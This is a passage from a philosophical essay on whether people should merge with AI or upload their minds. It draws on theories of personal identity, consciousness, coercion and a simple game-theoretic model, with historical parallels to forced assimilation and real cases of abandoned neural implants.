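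Even if Hanson is right about the first ems, he is describing an age of em that he thinks might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. For an em running a thousand times faster than a human, that would feel like one or two thousand years, long enough to experiment a great deal with minds. Bostrom thought only a single authority with the power to set rules worldwide could reliably stop the slide, because any country that protected leisure would lose to those that didn't. Gizmodo reports Hanson making the same point about minimum wages. He also thinks employers would evade them with hidden copies, and that stopping this might take draconian enforcement.

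### Uploads may arrive too late

Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations arrive before other kinds of AI can match people. In 2016 he thought emulations might take about a century, and that AI built in other ways would take two to four centuries if progress continued at its recent rate. Nobody has yet emulated a worm, and other AI has advanced far faster than he allowed for.

Schons estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. AI could shorten that timetable, but he doubts it would do so dramatically, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another and chemicals need time to soak into a brain. If he is right, and superhuman AI arrives within five years, as the heads of the leading AI companies predict, uploads will come well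 over a decade after AI that outperforms them.

For AI to speed up all the work of uploading, it would have to design better microscopes, run the laboratories and work out how billions of neurons behave from their structure. An AI system that could do this would already be better than the best neuroscientists, and probably better at most jobs than the people to be uploaded. A related difficulty, which Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that researchers who only partly understand the brain may be able to build brain-like AI before they can copy anyone faithfully.

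The order could still change if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI but allowed brain research to go on, or if AI progress stalled while imaging kept improving. Uploads could then appear in a world that still needed human minds. But the first ones would be expensive. Schons estimates that even a simple model of a human brain would need 20,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour each, that is $40,000 an hour, a thousand times what Ana earned before she uploaded.

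If capable AI comes first, Hanson's arithmetic applies to the uploads too. Suppose hardware has become so cheap that Ana again costs $2 an hour, but an AI system does her work for $1. She and every other upload are now in Ben's position. In this case, the third premise of the argument from the comparison is too favorable to uploading, because Ana would have given up her body without gaining relevance.

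Ana would also have to pay for her hardware. Tsomah, the Kiowa landowner, sold her land when she could not pay the tax on it, and an upload who cannot pay for her hardware stops running. Ana could make her savings last by running more slowly, since a slower copy needs less computing. Running at full speed would cost about $17,500 a year. Running at a hundredth of that speed would cost $175, and she would experience less than four days for each year that passed outside. She might be safe and comfortable for a very long time if the computers' owners left her alone.

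## What would survive of a person and of humanity

Enfranchisement changed Elias Hill's legal status, but he was still the same man. Officials who promoted assimilation could take this for granted, as Richard Pratt did when he promised to "save the man". A person might not survive uploading. A copy of someone's brain running on a computer might remember that person's childhood and sincerely but mistakenly believe that it was that person.

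"The same person" can mean someone whose character hasn't changed or someone who still exists. A soldier who comes home "a different person" has changed in character but still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes these meanings, because someone has to go on existing in order to change. Boarding schools and enfranchisement laws tried to change what sort of people their subjects were. With uploading, it is unclear whether the person would still exist.

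### Three tests of survival

On the bodily test, a person is a living animal and survives exactly as long as the animal does. On the brain test, she survives as long as enough of her brain keeps working. On the psychological test, she survives as long as there is someone whose memories, beliefs and character derive from hers in an unbroken chain.

The three tests give the same answer in ordinary life, so philosophers use imaginary cases in which their answers differ. Suppose surgeons move Ana's brain into Ben's empty skull. By the bodily test, Ben now has a new brain and Ana has an empty skull, while by the other two tests Ana has a new body. Most people find the second description more natural, which helps to explain why most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century favour some version of the psychological test. But the bodily test fits other beliefs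 better. Parents who look at an ultrasound picture think they are seeing someone who will grow up, yet a twelve-week fetus has no memories or beliefs to connect it psychologically to the later person.

The psychological test can't rely on memory alone. A student, for example, pays a fine for overdue library books. In middle age she is a lawyer and remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If memory alone determined identity, the student would be the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer the same person as the old woman, but the student would not be the same person as the old woman, which is impossible. Philosophers therefore look for a chain of causes in which each stage of a mind grows out of the one before.

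Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could form a link in that chain. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers cites a 2009 survey about a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Among philosophers who favoured the psychological test, 67% thought the traveller would survive and 22% thought they would die.

Ana might upload in three ways. A destructive scan would slice and image her brain, as in the procedure researchers are working towards. A harmless scan would copy her brain and leave her alive, though nobody knows how to do this in enough detail. In gradual replacement, tiny devices would take over from her neurons one at a time until none remained.

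| | Bodily test | Brain test | Psychological test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | Ana dies | Ana dies | Ana survives, if a scan can be a link in the chain |
| Harmless scan | Ana survives in her body | Ana survives in her body | Two beings continue her mind |
| Gradual replacement | Ana survives while her body lives | Unclear | Ana survives |

Sam Altman seems to have chosen the destructive scan for himself. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he signed up in 2018 with a start-up called Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies. Someone who is about to die anyway has little to lose from that gamble, but a healthy person who only wants to stay relevant has much more to lose. In a 2020 survey, about a thousand philosophers considered a case in which a digital emulation replaces someone's brain, and 54% leaned towards calling it death, while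 28% leaned towards survival.

### Schneider and the man in the scanner

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI might end their own lives without knowing it. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, illustrates this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android will take over his property and legal identity, while the original Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon. Jake expects to wake up as the android, but finds himself still in the scanner, still ill, and realises that the copy will have the life he wanted for himself.

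Schneider criticizes patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing that could run on any suitable hardware. She attributes versions of it to Kurzweil and Bostrom. If patternism is true, the android and the man on the moon are both Jake, because both have his pattern. But one of them could die while the other lived, so they can't be the same person. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough, and suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner meets this condition, but the android doesn't because it starts somewhere else.

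On this view, killing the original would not make the android Jake. If it isn't Jake while he is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his body could change that. Someone could reply that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, so the android is Jake only if there is no better candidate. But then whether the android was Jake would depend on what had happened to somebody else. A writer on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, compares copying a brain to an early embryo splitting into identical twins. Each twin is a new individual, and there is no clear answer to whether the embryo survived.

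Schneider also worries about implants. In *The Future of the Mind*, she describes someone who adds a chip to improve her memory, adds another years later to connect her to the internet, and keeps going until it is unclear whether she is still herself. Schneider's requirement of a continuous path doesn't explain what would go wrong, because a brain that changes piece by piece inside the same skull meets that requirement. If the enhancements ended the person's life, it would have to be because she had lost too much of her brain or her character, and nobody has a principled way to say how much loss is too much.

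### One per cent of a brain at a time

Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload, and is fairly confident that a person would survive it. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that respond to signals exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. His argument has two premises:

1. Replacing 1% of a brain doesn't end a person, so the man after each month is the man from the month before.
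2. If that is true of all 100 steps, the man at the end is the man who began.

Chalmers offers anyone who rejects the first premise a smaller step, down to replacing a single neuron, since people lose neurons all the time without dying. He then imagines speeding up the replacement, from years to hours to seconds, and finds no obvious point at which it would become fatal. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which looks much like a destructive scan, so if gradual replacement is safe, perhaps the scan is too.

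Critics can compare the argument to taking sand from a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. A person might likewise survive to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers asks why, in that case, the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain isn't slowly killing everyone. One answer is that the body mostly replaces molecules within living cells, and most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, whereas the surgeons in his thought experiment would remove the cells themselves.

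Someone who is sure that the android isn't Jake, and who accepts that fast copying and slow replacement don't differ in any important way, can instead conclude that slow replacement kills people too. Some of Chalmers's critics think so. Chalmers allows that the stages in between may matter, as they seem to for a ship. Most people would call it the same ship if its owners replaced the planks one by one over many years, but not if they built a duplicate from scratch. He says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

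The safest method is also the furthest from being possible. Replacing 1% of a human brain's 86 billion neurons each month would mean replacing more than 300 every second for over eight years, and nobody can yet replace even one in this way. If uploading methods are developed in the order researchers expect, the first people to upload will have to use the one that worries Chalmers most.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

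The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about whether a future person would be them. His best-known argument, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), relies on the fact that someone can live after surgeons remove half of the upper brain. If surgeons destroyed one half of Ana's brain and moved the other into a new body, she would survive by the psychological test. If they instead saved both halves and put each in its own body, the two resulting people couldn't both be Ana, since they would not be each other. Neither would have a better claim to be her, so strictly speaking, Ana would no longer exist.

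Yet Ana would have no good reason to ask the surgeons to destroy one half so that she could survive in the other, because both halves will carry on her memories and plans. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. Ana has reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with her, whether or not that person is her.

For Parfit, a destructive scan that worked would therefore be about as good as ordinary survival. His view also makes it less troubling to delete Hanson's temporary workers, the 999 copies of Ana whom an employer deletes each evening. Each copy loses an afternoon that nobody will remember, but the Ana who relaxed that morning lives on in the copy that remains. Jake's case is harder because he despaired, although Parfit thought that even someone about to die should consider having a replica live on almost as good as surviving. Parfit would say that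 Jake's despair rests on a belief in some deep fact about which of the two is really him, and that no such fact exists. He may be right, but few people in Jake's position could believe it.

Parfit also considered fusion, in which two people become one, and held that each could survive to some degree. Fusion is a better model for merging with AI than Jake's scan. Suppose Ana joined with an AI system that supplied a hundred times as much of the resulting mind's knowledge, habits and wishes as she did. There would be no moment of death, and a chain of causes would connect her to the merged mind. But even if that mind still used her name, very little of what it thought or wanted would come from her, and on Parfit's view that is a real loss.

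### Whether anyone would be conscious

All of these views assume that an upload would have experiences. If it behaved as Ana would but saw and felt nothing, it would give her almost none of what she wanted from survival.

Biological theories of consciousness hold that only living things can have it, so an emulated brain would no more feel pain than a simulated rainstorm would make anything wet. Functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. On this view an emulated brain could be conscious, just as a simulated computer is still a computer. Chalmers favours functionalism. He concedes that nobody understands how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons.

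Chalmers's main argument again uses gradual replacement. Each new circuit does exactly what the old tissue did, so Ana keeps saying that the sunset looks red. Her experience must vanish suddenly, fade over many replacements, or stay as it was. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take her from a rich inner life to none. If it faded, she would at some stage see only dull grey while sincerely insisting that she saw red. She would be badly wrong about her own experience even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, so he concludes that her experience would stay as it was.

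People can be wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, who have lost their sight through damage to the visual parts of the brain, insist that they can still see. But they walk into furniture and make up explanations, so their brains are clearly not working normally, whereas Ana's would be. The condition makes fading easier to imagine but doesn't refute Chalmers.

A more practical difficulty is that the argument applies only to perfect substitutes, and the first human emulations will probably be much rougher copies. O'Connor (2026) describes scientists who reject comparing brains to computers, some of whom think consciousness arises from an exchange between brain and body. A functionalist could reply that the body could be emulated too, but this would make the task even larger. Schneider once told Nautilus that an upload would not be conscious, but in *Artificial You*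 she treats the question as open. In the 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected it.

Asking an upload could not settle whether it is conscious. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain layer by layer while the patient is awake. The patient holds a button that switches between the living layer and its simulation, and the surgeon removes the tissue only once the patient can't tell them apart. But the simulation would make the patient report no difference whether or not any experience had been lost. Chalmers expects that once people's friends and relatives have partly uploaded and behave as they always did, few will doubt that these uploads are conscious. He is probably right, but people would stop doubting even if the uploads were not conscious. A whole population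 might upload because earlier uploads recommended it, though their recommendations would be no evidence that experience survives. The Menominee, by contrast, could see what termination had done to them and organise to reverse it.

### Belonging, way of life and self-rule after merging

Even if the optimists are right and everyone who merges or uploads survives as a conscious being, humanity could still lose the other three things a people can lose: its members' sense of belonging, its way of life and its self-rule. Assimilation policy also left people alive while putting these at risk.

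A modest implant threatens none of them. A sense of belonging would probably last for some time even with closer merging and uploading. An uploaded Ana would remember her parents and her schooldays, and probably still think of herself as human. Later minds might not, particularly if they began as copies of adults or blends of several people and had never been children. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, expects uploads to share memories and personality traits so freely that they would dissolve into one "giant amorphous digital hive mind". No separate members would then be left to belong to anything. But running on a computer doesn't force people to pool their memories, and the ems in Hanson's book remain individuals.

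The human way of life would suffer more. Much of what people do together, including eating, having sex, nursing a sick child and burying the dead, depends on having bodies that grow, tire and die. Uploads could share a virtual meal, but it would not nourish them, and like the Crow after the buffalo were gone, they might keep performing an act that no longer made sense. Mathematics, music, jokes and gossip would survive uploading much better.

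Humanity has no single government, but so far humans have made every law, including the laws about who counts as a person. Merged people would keep that power only if the human part of each merged mind made the decisions. Uploads would need to control their own hardware, and Torres doubts that the rich people who own the computers would share them. An upload who rented her hardware would depend on its owner for every second of her life, which would give the owner more power than any Indian agent ever had.

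### Successors of any kind

Some people would accept these losses because they think very different successors could carry on what matters about humanity. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children", and expected them to take over from biological humans as children take over from their parents. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argues that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to a news report that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans, at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Altman also uses the language of family when he writes that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants".

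An AI system built from scratch might inherit very little of how human minds work, whereas children inherit nearly all of it from their parents. This weakens the comparison between AI successors and children, though it has some appeal because parents don't usually require their children to live as they did. Before handing over the future, Scott Alexander would want to know, among other things, whether the successors were conscious, whether they were distinct individuals, and whether they cared about art, science and philosophy. An AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips would carry on nothing that humans valued, even though humans had created it. Uploads would be safer successors in this respect, since they would begin as human minds.

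Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, calls all of this "pro-extinctionist". Torres argues that digitised people would be a new species, so Altman's proposal to save humanity from extinction would itself make humanity extinct. Torres objects only to technologies that would replace human life with something else, not to pacemakers or cochlear implants, which help people live as humans.

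Torres sometimes reads too much into Altman's words. In Truthdig, Torres says Altman predicted slavery for everyone who refuses to merge. In the interview behind this claim, Altman said that without a merge, either humans would enslave AI or AI would enslave humans. That prediction does not cover people who stayed out while others merged. Altman also counts close friendship with a chatbot as a kind of merge, which would not make anyone extinct, though Torres doubts that Altman means it.

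"Extinction" can also describe two different events. Dodos died out and left no descendants. When one species turns into another, biologists call it pseudoextinction, because the old species no longer exists but its line continues. If everyone uploaded and everyone survived, humanity would end in this second way. Torres therefore needs to explain why the end of a species would be bad even if none of its members had died. This is the fourth premise of the argument from the comparison, applied to humanity.

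### Williams and loyalty to humanity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams offered a reason of this kind in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (published in 2006). He thought the universe had no point of view from which humans could be more important than other creatures, but he saw nothing irrational in caring about human beings because they are human. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the person is.

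Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who were much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They had learned from long experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture caused trouble, so they proposed to rid humans of it painlessly. Some people would collaborate and others would resist. Williams compared the resisters to an ethnic group defending itself against assimilation by a larger one, and thought their loyalty made ethical sense. He noted one large difference between the cases. Humans and aliens could not have children together, so they could not gradually become one people. Merging would remove that barrier between humans and AI.

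*A Sensible Speciesism?*, by the philosopher Christopher Grau, defends Williams against Julian Savulescu's objection that loyalty to a species is as arbitrary as loyalty to a race. Williams thought racists go wrong by treating other people, who can answer for themselves, only as a problem to manage. Nonhuman animals can't answer for themselves, but an upload could, so Williams's argument doesn't justify treating uploads as mere things.

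Williams shows that people can want humanity to last without being bigots, but he leaves open whether merged and uploaded people would count as part of humanity. If Ana's sister uploaded, Ana might feel that loyalty required her to stand by her sister, not to treat her as one of the aliens.

### Scheffler on why others must come after us

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason that depends less on species. He asks his audience to suppose that each of them will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be appalled, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. They might also lose interest in much of what they were doing. A cancer researcher who expects a cure to take a century carries on because other people will complete the work and benefit from it. Without them,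 she would have little reason to continue. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to people than their own.

The asteroid is horrifying partly because it would kill people's friends and children, so Scheffler also considers a world in which nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he predicts "apathy, anomie, and despair" even in that world.

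If everyone uploaded, there might be no more children, as in the infertile world. But people would not have to die, so the researcher could finish her project herself. Whether this would be enough depends on why people want others to come after them. Scheffler thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People join traditions so that others will look after what they value once they are gone. They also like to think of the future as "a party one had to leave early", where they would still know some of the guests. *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018) divides such reasons into love, interest, valuation and reciprocity.

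For most of this, successors need to care about some of the same things, but they don't need human bodies. An uploaded Wampanoag who kept speaking the language would do more for Jessie Little Doe Baird's work than a biological descendant with no interest in it.

Scheffler also helps with a problem Charles Taylor raised, which is that protecting the people who currently depend on a culture gives no reason to want Cree speakers in a hundred years. Cree speakers today value their language, and wanting it to continue is part of valuing it. Scheffler observes that for some people the survival of their community matters nearly as much as the survival of those they love. The fourth premise is therefore true in a limited form. A group's survival can matter even when every member survives, because it matters to the members, though this reason would disappear if they all stopped caring.

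### An alien fleet

Alexander tests the view that more advanced minds should replace humans by imagining an alien fleet approaching Earth. In his scenario, scientists intercept the fleet's messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are conscious, have hopes and dreams, and have far better technology than humans. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to stop them if someone found a way, such as a computer virus. He doesn't think this makes anyone a bigot, since it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He explains that the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not happen by force.

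In a variant of the story, the fleet harms nobody. The aliens offer a new body and a place on board to anyone who wants them, and leave the earth to those who stay. Over two centuries everybody accepts, until the last village is empty. Alexander's objection about rights no longer applies, but Scheffler's reasons for regret still do. The villagers who hoped that someone would keep up their festivals after them have lost something. Replacement may therefore be a loss even when everyone consents to it. Most of the exits that colonial governments offered fell between force and free consent, because the same governments also punished people for staying as they were.

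### Going back

People who left a colonised group often had somewhere to return to. First Nations women who had lost their status through marriage could regain it from 1985, and many of their bands were still there. The Menominee reopened their membership roll after nineteen years. Some Australians whom officials had taken from their families as children later found relatives who remembered them. Return was often slow and incomplete, but it was possible because those who left were still human and others had stayed.

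Merging could remove both conditions. A surgeon can take out an implant, though someone who has relied on one for decades might cope badly without it. Torres thinks students who depend on AI might already experience its sudden loss as a serious but reversible form of brain damage. A destructive scan leaves no brain to go back to. An upload could control a robot, or perhaps one day a body grown for the purpose, but it would be more like a newcomer to human life than someone returning to it.

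If enough people refused to merge, they could keep a human community going for anyone who merged and later changed their mind. If everyone merged, only records would remain, such as films, libraries, genomes and perhaps frozen embryos. Baird reconstructed the Wampanoag language from old documents, but she taught it to people who already thought of themselves as Wampanoag, including her daughter. Children raised by AI systems from stored embryos would have far better records but no living relatives to tell them what the records left out.

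### Joining a society that does not exist yet

An enfranchised Canadian joined a society that already had courts, schools, churches and a settled idea of who was a citizen. Its members often treated him badly, but he could find out in advance what he was joining. Nobody can tell Ana whether a society of merged minds would give each of her copies a vote, or whether it would count her and her AI as one member or two.

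That uncertainty also gives her an opportunity. The 250 or so people who enfranchised by 1920 could do little to change a country of more than eight million. The first people to merge with AI might write the rules of their new society, and AI systems trained on human writing would already share much of their culture. Both sides might become something new. On the northern plains, the children of First Nations women and European fur traders formed a people of their own, the Métis. Many of them spoke Michif, which combines Cree verbs with French nouns, and since 1982 Canada's constitution has recognised them as one of the country's Aboriginal peoples.

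The Métis emerged while fur traders and First Nations still needed each other. The traders depended on local people for food, guides and family connections, so neither side could dictate terms. Once the fur trade declined and settlers arrived in large numbers, Canada put down a Métis resistance by force in 1885, and many families lost their land. Merged humans could expect a similar say in their new society only while AI systems needed something from them. If workable implants and uploads come well after superhuman AI, as now seems likely, AI systems will have set most of that society's terms before the first merged humans join it.

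## Whether the choice to leave can be free

Ana might agree to merge even if AI systems had already set the terms. Adults are usually free to accept a bad bargain, but their agreement counts for less under some kinds of pressure. In 1944, for example, Sharon Nicholas's grandfather agreed to give up his Indian status to keep his children out of residential schools. Philosophers have tried to work out which kinds of pressure matter.

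### Threats, offers and baselines

A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes a threat, and an employer who proposes to pay for work makes an offer. A threat would leave someone worse off if they refused, while an offer would leave them better off if they accepted. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the person would have fared otherwise, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* traces much of the modern debate to an article Nozick published in 1969.

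Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. The owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because it would spare the slave a beating, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns him. Nozick thought the right baseline was the one the slave would prefer, so the owner is threatening him.

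Under the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave them worse off than a baseline and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting. *Payment in challenge studies* uses this test to defend paying volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect with a disease. The money makes them better off, and they can still say no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer usually set the baseline at what a person has a right to, but he allowed other baselines depending on the question.

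Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman's example was an employer who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing him from looking for a better one. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother sleeps with him. The millionaire didn't cause the illness, but Feinberg called the offer coercive because the mother could not bear to refuse it. On Wertheimer's test, the offer would be coercive only if the millionaire already owed her the money.

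### How free the historical exits were

Nicholas's grandfather had a right both to raise his children and to keep his status. Enfranchisement would keep his children at home, so it was an offer compared with what normally happened in 1944, but the government had created the danger it was offering to protect them from. He also had no reasonable alternative. The government's proposal meets both parts of Wertheimer's test, so his signature should not have bound him, let alone his descendants.

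A man who enfranchised because he wanted to vote was under less pressure. Canada still required him to give up his status to get a vote it owed him, but he could refuse and go on living much as before. The government wronged both men, though only the first was clearly coerced.

Senator Watkins made the Menominee's court award depend on termination. The money was already theirs, so this was a threat on either of Nozick's baselines, what would normally have happened or what morally should have happened. In Oklahoma, the Indian Office did not need a threat, because it issued fee patents to people who had refused them.

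A choice to leave can be coerced even when it is sensible, just as it is sensible to hand a robber the money. Taking away the option to leave would not have helped the people who chose it. John Parfitt, who wanted to join his football team in the pub, gained nothing when Western Australia refused to exempt him from the restrictions. Lifting them for everyone would have freed him, and anyone who still wanted to leave the group could then have done so for their own reasons.

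### When competition does the pressing

With merging, there may be nobody in the Canadian government's position. If Ana loses clients to merged rivals, those rivals haven't threatened her, just as the owners of power looms didn't threaten the handloom weavers they put out of work. Kiener notes that nearly all theorists think only a person or group can coerce someone, so on their view Ana would be under pressure but not coerced.

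But AI companies are partly responsible for that pressure. According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), entrepreneurs and investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be "willing — and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains. Altman heads OpenAI, which builds such AI, and co-founded Merge, which hopes to sell the augmentation. This looks a little like Canada's position in 1944, except that Canada controlled all the alternatives open to Nicholas's grandfather, whereas OpenAI controls few of Ana's, and its competitors would keep building AI if it closed.

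A government has more control over Ana's alternatives, because it could guarantee unmerged people an income and a say in public decisions. Whether failing to do so would coerce her depends on what it owes her. It is hard to see how anyone could have a right to remain useful, and the weavers had no right to customers. But people have a strong claim to a vote, a fair hearing in court and enough to live on, however poorly they compare with others. If Ana had to merge to get a better job, the government could reasonably leave the choice to her. If she had to merge to get food or a vote, it would be withholding what it owed her until she had brain surgery, and she would be no freer than many of the people who enfranchised.

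### The collective problem in numbers

Even if nobody coerces anyone, individual choices can add up to a result that everyone regrets. Suppose a score measures how well a person's life goes, including income and influence. Let *m* be the share of people who have merged, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The figures are invented:

- Staying unmerged pays 10 − 10*m*.
- Merging pays 12 − 6*m*.

As *m* rises, merged rivals take work from people who stay and outbid them for housing. People who merge also lose, because part of the benefit of merging came from being ahead of everyone else.

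| Share merged | Staying | Merging | Staying, with at least 8 guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| A quarter | 7.5 | 10.5 | 8 |
| Half | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Two thirds | 3.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Without the guarantee, merging yields 2 + 4*m* more than staying, so each person does better to merge whatever the others do. Everyone therefore merges and gets 6, though they would all have got 10 by staying. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A ban on merging would keep everyone at 10, but it would have to hold worldwide, and it could stop paralysed people from getting implants they badly need.

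Now suppose a government guarantees at least 8 to everyone who stays. People still gain by merging until two thirds have merged, at which point merging also gives 8. Nobody else then has a reason to merge, so merging stops and everyone gets 8.

With two thirds merged, each person who stays would have only 3.3 without help, so the government must add 4.7 per person to meet the guarantee. In this calculation, that money comes from elsewhere, such as the profits of AI companies. If it came from a tax on merged people instead, merging would lose its advantage sooner and stop once about 29% had merged, again with everyone at 8.

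These figures leave out any attachment to remaining human. Suppose everyone values it at 3 points. Before anyone has merged, staying is then worth 13 and merging 12, so nobody wants to go first. But if a quarter of people merge anyway, perhaps because an army requires it of its soldiers, both choices are worth 10.5. Beyond that share, everyone else is better off merging too. Loyalty can therefore hold a group together for a long time, but the group can break up quickly once enough members have left. On this reasoning, Canadian bands that petitioned against enfranchisement were not overreacting, even though almost nobody had taken it at the time.

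The problem disappears if merging benefits everyone. Suppose merged people make medical discoveries and share them, so that staying is worth 10 + 2*m* and merging is worth 12 + 4*m*, where *m* is the share of people who have merged. Everyone then merges and ends up with 16. A lone holdout would have nearly 12, which is more than the 10 they started with, so nobody needs protection from other people's choices.

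Merging might also benefit everyone who does it while ruining those who refuse. If *m* is the share of people who have merged, staying might be worth 10 − 10*m* and merging 12 + *m*. When nearly everyone has merged, each merged person then has about 13, while a person who refuses for religious reasons has almost nothing. The majority has no cause for regret, and only the few who refuse need the guarantee. If 1% of people held out, keeping them at 8 would take less than a tenth of a point from each merged person.

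### Who controls the way out

Whether an exit is fair depends partly on the pressure to leave, and also on who can leave, who can reverse the choice and how leaving affects other people.

| | Historical exits | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides eligibility | Officials and magistrates | Manufacturers, doctors and regulators, along with the price |
| Who can revoke it | Officials, in Australia | A manufacturer that withdraws support or fails |
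| Who has no say | Wives, children and descendants in Canada | Children whose parents have them implanted |
| What happens to those who stay | They may lose land and numbers | They compete with merged people |

The Argus II shows how a manufacturer can give someone an ability and then let it lapse. The implant stimulated the retina to give blind people limited black-and-white vision, enough for one to make out the stripes of a crosswalk. Powell and Zhou (2026), in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, put the cost at about $500,000 per patient, including surgery and rehabilitation. Candidates had to be physically, socially and psychologically fit for the surgery and rehabilitation. These requirements had a medical purpose, unlike the tests of character in Canada's 1857 Act, but they also kept most people out.

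About 350 people received the implant. Its manufacturer, Second Sight, never made a profit. It began phasing out the device in 2019 and paused technical support in 2020, and some users went blind again. Ross Doerr, a user, said in a recording broadcast by Science Friday that "lifetime support" had turned out to mean support for as long as the company lasted.

Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, had an implant made by the company NeuroVista that warned her when a seizure was likely. Over two years she came to feel that she and the device were one. Then NeuroVista ran out of money. The implant still worked, but its battery would last only three years, so surgeons had to remove it. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers, as the Star-Telegram reported. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, who studied her case in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), concluded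 that the removal had deprived her of abilities she had gained through the device.

People in such trials usually agree in advance that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that this agreement should not be final, because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like to depend on an implant. They want researchers to ask participants periodically whether they still agree, and to let them leave a trial without giving up the device.

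Permission to keep an implant is of limited use without batteries, repairs and software. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* points out that insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining experimental devices, and that manufacturers can stop making compatible parts. *The ethics of explantation* quotes the medical ethicist Joseph Fins, who thinks researchers and sponsors who implant a device should have to pay for the patient's continuing care. A bankrupt sponsor can't do that, so governments might also need to require an insurance fund, or make failing companies release their designs.

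Australian officials revoked exemption certificates to punish behaviour, whereas Second Sight and NeuroVista stopped supporting their implants because they were short of money. The person who loses the benefit is just as dependent in either case. An Aboriginal man who lost his certificate went back to living under the protection laws, but he kept his skills. Someone who lost an AI link after relying on it for twenty years might be less capable than people who had never merged.

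Children present a harder problem, because they can lose the benefit if the decision waits until they are old enough to consent. Cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear speech, work best for children born deaf if surgeons fit them in the first few years of life. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of these implants for children, partly because it regarded deaf people as a community with its own language. By 2000 it accepted the implants as one choice parents might make. If brain interfaces also worked best in early childhood, parents would have to decide for their children, and refusing would shape a child's life as much as accepting.

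### What the law protects

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, rejects both explicit and implicit coercion to use brain technology. Under it, workers must opt in to any such technology and be able to opt out at any time, and employers should consult them before introducing it. Healthy children should not receive it just to improve their performance. The Recommendation does not forbid adults to enhance themselves, but it asks governments to ensure that enhancement does not worsen inequality or lead to discrimination.

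UNESCO's 194 member states negotiated its framework on neurotechnology ethics, but the framework is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). The proposals that the UN Secretary-General made in August 2026 are not binding either. He asked governments to ban compulsory brain-based lie detection and to require consent that people can withdraw (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026). The report behind these proposals warned that courts might one day admit brain signals from a gaming headset as evidence (Global Issues, *Could your brain data be used against you?*, 2026).

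Chile has had binding protection since 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an Emotiv headset, which recorded his brain signals through the scalp. The American company stored the recordings on its own servers, and he sued. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

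The ruling gave Girardi control over his recordings, but it would not help him if he lost his job to someone with an implant. Privacy law can stop a company from misusing brain data, but it does little about the pressure on people to connect their brains.

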